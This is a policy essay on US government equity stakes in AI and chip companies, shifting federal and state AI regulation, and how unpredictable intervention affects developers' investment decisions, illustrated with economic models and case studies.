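Any scheme that sends money to households would have to involve Congress, because under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress has appropriated.

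### The Intel deal

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered companies grants to build chip factories in the United States. Intel won billions of dollars under Biden, but much of the money had not arrived when Trump took office. In August 2025 the government converted $5.7 billion of those grants and $3.2 billion of other awards into shares, according to Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*. The government received 433 million shares at a little over $20 each and became Intel's largest shareholder, as Klaassen (2026) recounts in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

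Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the directors on most matters. A five-year warrant lets the government buy more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business. The warrant therefore discourages Intel from selling the factories that the grants were meant to support.

The deal also weakened an existing safeguard. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants on terms that let the government reclaim money or share in profits, and the government dropped those terms when it became a shareholder. That may have made Intel more attractive to other investors, but the government gave up some of its power to enforce the grant agreement in exchange for a financial interest in Intel's share price.

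The investment has done very well so far. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the stake was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, and 金融界 puts its peak at $61 billion and its value in late October at about $41 billion. Trump treats this as proof that the policy works. The gain is good evidence that the government bought at a good time, but weaker evidence that owning the shares helped Intel, since investors bid up many chip companies during the AI boom. Part of the gain also came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who had expected the company to receive the grants without giving up any shares.

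One of them, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware in April 2026. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel unlawful agency decisions. The main question is whether Commerce could legally demand shares in exchange for grants Intel had already won. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, welcomed the suit because Congress had not challenged the administration's broad reading of the law.

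### A golden share and a cut of chip sales

The government can also get control without a large shareholding. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed the president's approval to take over US Steel. To secure that approval, US Steel gave the government a golden share, which carries special rights out of proportion to its value. This one pays no dividend but lets the government veto plant closures and certain other business decisions.

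The administration soon used this influence. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company reversed its decision after Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would not allow the plan. Protecting the plant was one of the veto's stated purposes, so this was not an abuse. But Lutnick did not have to publish reasons or show that closing the plant would harm national security.

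A golden share in an AI developer might usefully let the government stop the company from selling itself to a foreign buyer or moving its model's weights abroad. It could also let an official delay a release with a phone call. The government obtained its golden share in US Steel because a foreign buyer needed its permission for the purchase. It has no such leverage over an American developer that isn't for sale, though it has other kinds, such as export licences and contracts.

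Some arrangements give the government a share of a company's revenue without making it a shareholder. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. Trump later set a 25 per cent share for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.

The legal basis for the original deal was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15 per cent payment. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States, which applies to chips made in Taiwan that pass through the country on their way to China. A tariff has a clearer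 statutory basis, although Nvidia is still paying to export.

Charging for a licence makes the security judgement harder to trust. Giving the US Treasury 15 per cent of the price does not make a chip safer if it would help the Chinese military, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless one. Officials can reply that most risks fall in between, and that a charge discourages marginal sales while raising public revenue. But the government gets $150 million from a $1 billion sale only if BIS approves it, which gives the government a financial reason to approve.

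### What would the public gain?

Trump and Sanders both argue that ordinary people should share in the wealth AI creates. AI companies trained their models on text and images that millions of people made, and some of those people may lose their jobs to the models. If a few investors collect most of the gains, the public may reasonably ask for a share. Altman has argued that a public financial stake is the best way to provide that share, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

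Government stakes would bring households modest sums, although Trump promised they would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). At the valuations Deutscher used in July, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion in OpenAI and $48.25 billion in Anthropic, or about $700 in total for each of America's roughly 130 million households. A fund that kept the capital and paid out 4 per cent a year would send each household $28. Sanders's 50 per cent stake would raise that to about $280 a year if the companies kept their value, but investors would probably pay much less for a company after the government had taken half of it.

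The payments could grow with the companies, and even a small stake would matter if AI developers became ten times as valuable. But a public fund need not own shares in companies that its own government regulates. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, and Alaska's spreads its money across many investments. OpenAI's proposed fund would be more concentrated, since it would invest in AI developers and businesses that use their products.

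Taxes can also give the public a share of companies' profits. The federal government already takes 21 per cent, a much bigger claim than owning 5 per cent of the shares. A stake gains value while a developer is growing but has no profit to tax. A tax, however, applies to every company at the same rate, and officials do not have to negotiate it with each chief executive.

Gaining influence is a weaker reason for the government to buy a small stake. A shareholder with 5 per cent can attend meetings and vote, but cannot stop the other shareholders from approving a risky plan. The government may even agree to vote with management, as it did with Intel. To affect safety, it would need a veto, a director or a right to see test results. Congress could require all of these by law without the government buying shares, and the law would also cover developers that refused to sell shares.

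### When a safety decision moves the share price

Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a developer worth $800 billion, so its holding is worth $40 billion. The company applies for a licence to export its next model. Approval would raise the company's value by 10 per cent, and refusal would lower it by the same amount. The government would gain $4 billion if it approved the licence and lose $4 billion if it refused, so approval would be worth $8 billion more to it than refusal, even before anyone had tested the model.

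If the government owns 5% of one company and none of a rival of the same size, an order that took the rival's model off the market might move $80 billion in value to the first company. The government would gain $4 billion even though customers had lost a product and nobody had created anything.

If the government owned 5 per cent of both companies, its gain on one would cancel its loss on the other. This is a good argument for Altman's suggestion of equal stakes, but equal stakes would remove only the government's reason to favour one of these firms over the other. A strict safety rule that cut both companies' value by 10 per cent would cost the government $8 billion instead of $4 billion. The government would also have a reason to protect both from a newcomer in which it had no shares.

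The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through taxes, and $4 billion is tiny beside annual federal spending of around $7 trillion. A civil servant reading a test report is unlikely to think about either number. Politicians are more likely to notice a share price because it is public and easy to boast about. Speaking to Fortune about the Intel gains, Trump asked, "Do I get credit for it?", according to Malay Mail. A president who wants that credit may be displeased with an agency whose decision lowers the share price.

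The timing of a stock-market listing could make the conflict worse. OpenAI reportedly hopes that going public will raise its valuation to $1 trillion. The value of a 5 per cent stake would then rise from $42.6 billion to $50 billion. If testers found a serious flaw in a new model the week before the listing, delaying the model could put much of that $7.4 billion gain at risk. The decision might fall to Commerce, which holds the Intel shares and also runs BIS.

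Officials' private investments create the same problem more directly. CBS News reported that Trump personally owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while he pushed for the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the stock soared as a result. This does not show that he acted for the money, but it makes his motives harder to judge. A government stake in Nvidia would add a second financial interest.

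### Do governments go easy on companies they own?

Some of the closest evidence comes from American environmental law, which applies to both public and private facilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared the two groups' compliance with the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break the clean-air rules, and those that did were about 20 per cent less likely to pay a fine. Regulators may see little point in fining a public hospital, since taxpayers bear the cost. A 5 per cent stake in a private developer is also a much weaker tie than full ownership, so the effect on AI companies could be far smaller.

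State ownership can also help politicians do favours for their friends. In *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (2005), Khwaja and Mian studied loans to more than 90,000 companies in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002. They counted a company as political if one of its directors had run for office. These companies borrowed 45 per cent more than others and had 50 per cent higher default rates. Only government banks gave them special treatment. Pakistan's institutions were weaker than America's, but both kinds of bank operated in the same country, so ownership is a likely cause of the difference between them.

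Political connections matter in richer countries as well. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) matched 450 connected companies in 35 countries with similar unconnected ones. Governments bailed out about 11 per cent of the connected companies and 4 per cent of the others. The study counted a company as connected if a politician, or someone close to one, owned or ran part of it, so it does not measure state shareholdings. Its findings are more relevant to chief executives with personal ties to politicians than to government shares held through an arm's-length fund.

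*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) describes an experiment in which investment firms in China rated profiles of possible investors, with government ties assigned at random. The firms had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real investors. On average, private firms disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. Fear of political interference seemed to be the main reason. If American AI developers feel the same way, the companies most willing to accept government investment may be those that need help or protection.

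China also uses small "special management" shares in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has said that the arrangement does not affect its business outside China. The director cannot outvote the other two, but can see the company's plans and warn it about what officials will not tolerate. The size of a shareholding is therefore a poor guide to influence, especially in a country where the government can punish a company in many other ways. Outsiders cannot easily separate the director's effect from the effect of those other threats.

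The United States has regulated a company it partly owned. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury owned 61 per cent of the new company. In early 2010 federal safety officials pressed Toyota, one of General Motors' main rivals, over faults that could make cars accelerate unexpectedly. Some critics suspected that the government was protecting its investment. But Toyota's cars did have dangerous faults, and the company later admitted misleading customers and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case.

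Regulators passed up chances to investigate a deadly ignition fault in General Motors cars in 2007, when the government owned none of the company, and again in 2010, when it owned most of it. The 2007 failure shows that regulators could make this mistake without government ownership. Ownership caused a different problem in the Toyota case, where people had reason to doubt a sound safety decision because the government owned a competitor.

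### Was it an offer or a payment under pressure?

A company may give the government shares because it believes in public ownership, because it wants a favour or because it is afraid to refuse. Intel's case is unusually well documented. In early August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and on 11 August Tan met him at the White House. According to Quartz (2026), Trump told Fortune that he asked for 10 per cent of Intel "for free" and that Tan replied, "You have a deal".

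David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company records described in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Shapiro said the board could refuse the deal, but that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised the directors to consider the value of a friendly administration, including its help with customers. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, concludes that the board believed it had little choice.

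Shapiro's warning could have been an honest description of an unpredictable president. Intel's lawyers also say that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. But the directors had first judged the proposed terms unattractive, and they approved the deal two days later. Intel's gain was largely faster access to money that the government had already promised. The deal looks more like a payment under pressure than an ordinary investment. A hearing is scheduled for 10 December, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed at Intel's request.

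OpenAI's offer looks more voluntary because the company raised the idea itself, well before the government restricted Anthropic's models or asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman has also discussed it with Sanders, who cannot grant export licences. Still, a company can volunteer shares in the hope of gaining goodwill. The July talks took place while Washington was examining AI companies over the misuse of their models (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the question of regulatory conflicts at the time.

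Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give 5 per cent is also less generous than it sounds, since most of the shares would come from his competitors' investors. If the government adopted it, Anthropic might face an uninvited request for shares from the Commerce Department, which took its models offline in June. But Commerce lifted those controls without any reported discussion of a stake, which is some evidence that a developer did not need to give up shares to get its product back.

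An offer of shares from Nvidia would be harder to call voluntary. Trump helped Huang get his job back, and Primack argues that Trump has already shown he can bully the company's board. Nvidia also needs export licences to sell its best chips in China. If Huang offered the government shares, outsiders would have trouble telling whether he did it out of gratitude or fear.

To make any future offer easier to judge, the company should be able to refuse it without affecting decisions on its licences and contracts, its directors should record what officials said, and the government should publish the terms, including any promises made in return. Timing also matters, because shares that changed hands in the same week as a licence would look like payment for it, even if both sides denied it. If Congress set one rate for every developer above a certain size, no company could buy favour by volunteering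 more, though this would be a tax paid in shares.

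## Why do government decisions on AI conflict and reverse?

A government can reverse itself without acting capriciously. American policy on AI has changed since 2023 because a new president took office, that president changed course, his departments disagreed, and states passed laws he opposed. Each change may have an innocent explanation: an election, new evidence, models that improve faster than the rules, bargaining, or laws that give different officials different powers.

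### From Biden to Trump

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025, signalling lighter regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. His administration had promised that less oversight would help American companies get ahead of foreign competitors, as Liu (2026) recounts for the Federation of American Scientists. It also turned the AI Safety Institute, Biden's testing body, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

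The repeal came from the different view of regulation that Trump had campaigned on, not from any discovery about AI models. An open change of policy after an election, with a stated reason, is neither politicised nor capricious, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

New evidence explains Trump's decision in June 2026 to sign his own order on testing frontier models. Mondaq attributes the shift to models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Commentators disagreed about how much his policy had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes an administration with little desire to regulate, and Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* criticizes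 the order for not binding developers who would rather stay out. Trump had accepted Biden's view that the government should examine these models, but not that it should compel developers to cooperate.

Trump's officials were slower to remove the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some models. In May 2025 BIS said that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with friendly countries, and that it would not enforce it. But the bureau formally repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The election explains why the policy changed, but not why the formal repeal took 18 months. During that time companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some of them restated earlier BIS guidance. The control on model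 weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, though he relied on other powers.

### Nvidia's chips and China

Trump has also reversed his own policy. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, although the company had designed it to comply with American export limits. Three months later the administration let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By January 2026 officials were considering applications to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published in Ya Libnan. Caputo and Curi (2026) then reported in *Scoop* that Trump had three times approved a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips to China, but Commerce had not carried it out. The table lists the main decisions and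 officials' stated reasons.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration halts H20 sales to China | Chinese supercomputers might use the chips |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume H20 sales | Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to share revenue from some China sales in return for licences | Trump said the country should get something for its permission |
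| Late 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Sales would support American jobs, with conditions to protect security |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them | Applicants must meet extra security requirements |
| May, August and 5 November 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diversion, according to unnamed sources, and Commerce does not act | Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war |
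| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Remote access was a way round the limits on shipments |
| 20 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent says older chips need no further restrictions | "The proper chip restrictions are in place" |

Changing technology explains only a little of these reversals. By January 2026 the H200 was no longer among Nvidia's newest products, which matters if the aim is to keep China a generation behind. But if a Chinese supercomputer full of H20s was a danger in April 2025, one full of the more powerful H200s would be a greater danger, even if Americans could buy newer chips.

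Bargaining explains more of these conflicts and reversals. H20 sales resumed during talks over magnets, and the H200 decision followed a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In November Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back new restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A president may reasonably trade an export restriction for something the country needs more. But officials defend the same restrictions as national security measures, so companies have to follow trade talks to guess which chips officials will treat as security risks.

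The November rule followed a quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi's six sources said that Bessent, Hegseth and others pressed Lutnick to act and that he repeatedly stalled. On 5 November, after Trump had told the group to go ahead, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". Most of the quoted sources were exasperated with Lutnick. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him.

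New evidence does not explain the rule's timing well. By Caputo and Curi's account, the president and other officials had received a classified memo about a Megaspeed employee in May. The rule came out in mid-November, within days of a public scandal over the employee's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that led him to step down. Commerce did say, in a joint statement with the Justice Department, that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and that Justice had then taken charge of a criminal inquiry. Prosecutors sometimes prefer that other agencies wait, but neither department said this was why Commerce had held back.

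The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to tell the companies it regulates that somebody else wrote its rule. Export law gives BIS the job of issuing licences, so a chipmaker with a question about the rule has to ask an agency that has publicly distanced itself from it.

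The rule is more careful than this history suggests. It requires a licence to export chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 H200s. BIS controlled the chip instead of the customer's use of it, so it didn't have to argue that remote access is an export. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. This partly revives the Diffusion Rule's idea that Washington must monitor chips in third countries, but with fewer countries and a specific reason for each.

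China's government changed course too, which made American approvals less useful and would have left Nvidia uncertain even if American policy had been steady. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing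 was restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

### Departments with different powers

Trump was due to sign the order on testing frontier models on 21 May 2026, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Bessent's faction took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed, while Sacks argued against it. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had asked for a tougher order with compulsory tests. Twelve days after calling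 off the ceremony, Trump signed a version with a shorter testing period. He reached this compromise between factions clumsily, but it produced a published text that developers could read.

Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic the export letter despite the order's disclaimer about licensing. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it.

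Officials did have new evidence. Amazon's report of a bypass had reached them only the day before the letter. Divided authority also played a part. Other agencies were still designing the testing scheme, so officials with an urgent worry had no working review process. But Commerce could send a letter that took effect that evening.

These explanations account for the speed of the decision better than for the surprise it caused. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Anthropic says it had tested Fable with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe. The Cato Institute adds that the White House had not previously treated export controls as an option. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the officials who gave those assurances could not speak for the officials who sent the letter.

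*New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was winding its contracts with Anthropic down to zero by the end of the year while other agencies kept using the company's models. Court rulings explain most of this apparent contradiction, since they let the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic stand but not the government-wide ban. Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude without disagreeing with the Pentagon about security. Divided authority does not explain the NSA's use of Mythos as easily, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

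### Washington against the states

State legislatures have passed the binding rules on AI that Congress has not. The Trump administration objects that developers cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override state laws, and Republicans there have tried to do so. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how Republicans tried again in November through the annual defence bill.

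In December 2025 Trump signed an order that used his existing powers against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. In the order, he singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that disadvantage protected groups, and argued that the law might force models to give false answers.

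The Justice Department moved against the Colorado law in April 2026. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Preemption by Other Means* (2026), a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April and the state's attorney general paused work on the detailed rules. By July Colorado had repealed the law, though a new federal proposal still named it as a target, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The administration can claim some of the credit for the repeal, but Colorado's politicians had already postponed the law once because they had doubts about it.

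The campaign has had less effect on the state laws that matter most to frontier developers. California's frontier safety law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in 2027, and Illinois passed one in May, five months after Trump's order, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The effect of the funding threat is harder to trace, because a legislature can weaken a bill to protect its broadband funding without saying that is why.

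In August the Justice Department supported a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view. Musk advises Trump on technology, so the filing could be a favour, but it also fits a policy against state AI laws that the administration had announced eight months earlier. A better test of favouritism would be whether the department gives the same help to a company that the White House dislikes.

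Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department set up another task force in November, this time to coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI. Federal lawyers are challenging some state limits on harmful uses of AI while promising to police harmful uses themselves. These positions are consistent if the aim is to make the federal government the only enforcer, but that would require national rules.

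Both the White House and the states have asked Congress for federal legislation. In March, the White House warned that a patchwork of state laws would hurt innovation. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties called for a comprehensive federal framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). This conflict comes mainly from the Constitution, which lets states legislate where Congress has not. Trump's threats are partly a bargaining tactic while Congress fails to agree.

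### Requests to delay or limit a release

Officials can also change a company's plans by request, without issuing a decision that anyone could reverse. The documented requests involve Anthropic, over access to Mythos and the withdrawal of Fable, and OpenAI, over the first release of GPT-5.6. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* lists Anthropic's promise to coordinate future launches with the government among the conditions of Fable's return. That promise lets officials raise objections earlier and in private.

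The government influenced the release of two models, but not through the June order's voluntary system, which was not ready until August. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy newsletter, argues instead that the government used that system to shape both releases within weeks.

Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), a blog post from March, gives a benign account of informal pressure. It describes "off the books" regulation in which companies kept security officials informed about their progress. Officials who saw something alarming would tell the president and Congress, which might then write stricter rules, so companies had a reason to release safe products. This can work faster than a statute and needs no law about technology that may be out of date in a year. But it depends on officials objecting before a release, and a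 source close to Anthropic said they did not do so with Fable.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was generally sympathetic to the administration, gave the best-known warning about this. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), published four days after the letter, he argued that the government's public signals had wrongly suggested Anthropic was free to release Fable. This is more pessimistic than the claim people sometimes attribute to him, that official signals now act as regulation. Sacks had played down the dangers of Mythos and praised OpenAI for making a comparable model widely available, and the order had disclaimed licensing. But Ball told every frontier developer that "in practice, you do need an explicit green light from the government now."

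Ball objected that busy officials had made a technical judgement in a hurry, with political prejudices about Anthropic. He did not think the government was wrong to want a say. He also called Anthropic obstinate and thought it was naive to rely on the letter of the law during a bitter dispute with the administration. He wanted Congress to pass a law that restrained both sides.

When Dean Ball wrote that everyone needed permission, his evidence came from one unusually unpopular company. The request to OpenAI strengthened his case because OpenAI had no public feud with the White House. On 26 June, in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. By then he had a personal interest in the subject because he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's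 *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) independently reached a similar view, describing the system as essentially a licensing regime even after Commerce lifted the controls.

The innocent explanation for these requests is that no statute clearly lets an official ask for a two-week delay while someone checks a model. The official can either telephone the company or use a much harsher power designed for something else. A company may prefer a request to an export letter, but it also needs to know whose request counts. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, suggests that a new model probably needs agreement from several offices, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon, and that nobody outside knows how many others have a veto. Richmond reported Ball's estimate that about 15 people were improvising the whole policy.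 With so few people involved, one resignation or quarrel could change what a developer has to do without any change in the published rules.

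## How does unpredictable intervention affect developers' plans and trust?

A developer may spend months and billions of dollars on a model before learning whether anyone in government objects to its release. By then it cannot get the money back, and officials who raised no objection earlier can still change their minds. Economists worked out the effects of both problems decades ago, using factories and patents as examples.

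### The value of waiting

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, start with a factory that costs $1,600, makes one widget a year forever and is useless for anything else. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now brings an expected profit of $600. If the owner waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $773 in today's money, even though the owner misses the first year's sale. The extra $173 is the value of keeping the choice open.

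Waiting is worthwhile only if the investor cannot recover the investment, will learn something useful and will still have the opportunity later. If the government blocks a model, the developer loses the money spent training it but can use the same data centre for another. But a developer that waits a year will probably find its rivals selling something better. Dixit and Pindyck accept that a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of competitors, so their theory probably fits frontier AI less well than factories.

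The prospect of good news does not offset the prospect of bad news, because an owner who waits to invest can still benefit when the good news comes. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. It suggests that officials cannot make up for the threat of a ban by hinting at future support.

### Promises that officials later want to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott asked why a well-meaning government might break its promises, using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will spend money on research. Once an invention exists, though, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that picked the best policy each day would cancel the patent. Inventors expect this and do less research.

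In the paper's two-period model, a government can have reason to abandon its plan even if it made the plan honestly. When it plans ahead, it takes into account how its later policy will affect what people do now. By the later period, people have already acted, so the government no longer considers that effect and a different policy looks best. A government that reconsiders every decision on its merits can therefore get worse results than one that has to follow a rule.

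Officials who want American companies to build powerful models have good reason to promise restraint before the companies spend their money. Once the money is spent and the model exists, an official who receives an alarming report can restrict the model without losing the investment. The licensing disclaimer in the June testing order did not prevent the export letter ten days later. The disclaimer was not a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be unlawful or would hurt whoever made it.

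Developers can also be tempted to promise caution to win approval, then become less cautious once customers are paying. When Anthropic added organisations to the approved list for Mythos and told officials only later, it gave them some reason to doubt its next assurance.

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that would be slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. For AI that exception is large, since a model that gives attack code to strangers could well be an emergency. Reputation can also help keep a government to its commitments, because a government that deals with the same few developers for years needs them to believe it, though officials who expect to leave in two years have less need to be believed.

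### An 18-day suspension in numbers

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build and then earns $20 million a day, after running costs, for 150 days until rivals overtake it. It earns $3 billion in total, for a profit of $1 billion. An 18-day suspension would cost the developer $360 million and cut the profit to $640 million. If the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such a suspension, its expected profit is 0.8 × $1,000 million + 0.2 × $640 million, or $928 million.

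Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that officials permanently ban the model on launch day, so that the developer loses the whole $2 billion. This lowers expected profit by $150 million, to $778 million. The reduction is about twice that from the possible suspension, although the ban is only a quarter as likely.

The model is still worth building. The chance of a ban would have to pass 30 per cent before the developer expected to lose money. But four other plans now look better than launching at once:

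- **Delay.** Officials will say within five days whether they would ban the model. The developer waits for the answer before spending anything, and loses five days of sales if it goes ahead.
- **A weaker model.** It costs $1 billion, earns $12 million a day and is not capable enough to worry officials.
- **A smaller launch.** For 15 days the developer sells only to vetted customers, at half the usual revenue. Officials raise their objections early, which cuts the chance of a suspension to 5 per cent and of a ban to 1 per cent.
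- **A second market.** The developer spends $50 million on checking customers' nationality. If an order covers only foreigners, it can keep selling to verified Americans, who bring in half its revenue.

| Plan | Profit if nobody intervenes | Expected profit with the risk of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | $1,000 million | $778 million |
| Delay | $900 million | $783 million |
| A weaker model | $800 million | $800 million |
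| A smaller launch | $850 million | $805 million |
| A second market | $950 million | $839 million |

Intervention turns launching at once from the best plan into the worst, but the differences between plans are small and depend on invented figures. If officials took six days to answer instead of five, delaying would be worse than launching at once. Not all of these changes are bad for the public. A smaller launch may reveal a real flaw, although a weaker model is less useful to hospitals and banks looking for flaws in their own systems.

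The same risks would take a larger share of a less profitable developer's expected profit. If the model still cost $2 billion but brought in only $2.2 billion, they would cut expected profit from $200 million to about $37 million. The example also assumes that every customer returns after a suspension. If one in ten left for good with 100 days of sales left, the developer would lose another $200 million.

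### What studies of other industries found

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced the best-known measure of policy uncertainty. The index counts articles in ten leading American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". People read about 12,000 articles to check the count. When the index rose, companies that depended on government spending had more volatile share prices and cut investment and hiring compared with other companies. In a statistical model of the whole economy, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall of about 6 per cent in investment.

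The comparison between companies is better evidence that policy uncertainty reduces investment than the economy-wide figure. That figure may partly reflect a weak economy, since bad times both lower investment and make governments change their policies. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that investment fell most at companies whose spending was hardest to reverse, as Dixit and Pindyck would predict.

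Newspaper counts are a poor measure of one company's dispute with the government. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, instead measured how much of each company's conference calls with investors concerned political risks. About nine-tenths of the variation was specific to individual companies rather than shared across their industry or the wider economy. Companies facing more political risk invested and hired less, and spent more on lobbying and political donations. A developer that feels threatened may therefore hire more lobbyists, which could make later government decisions more political.

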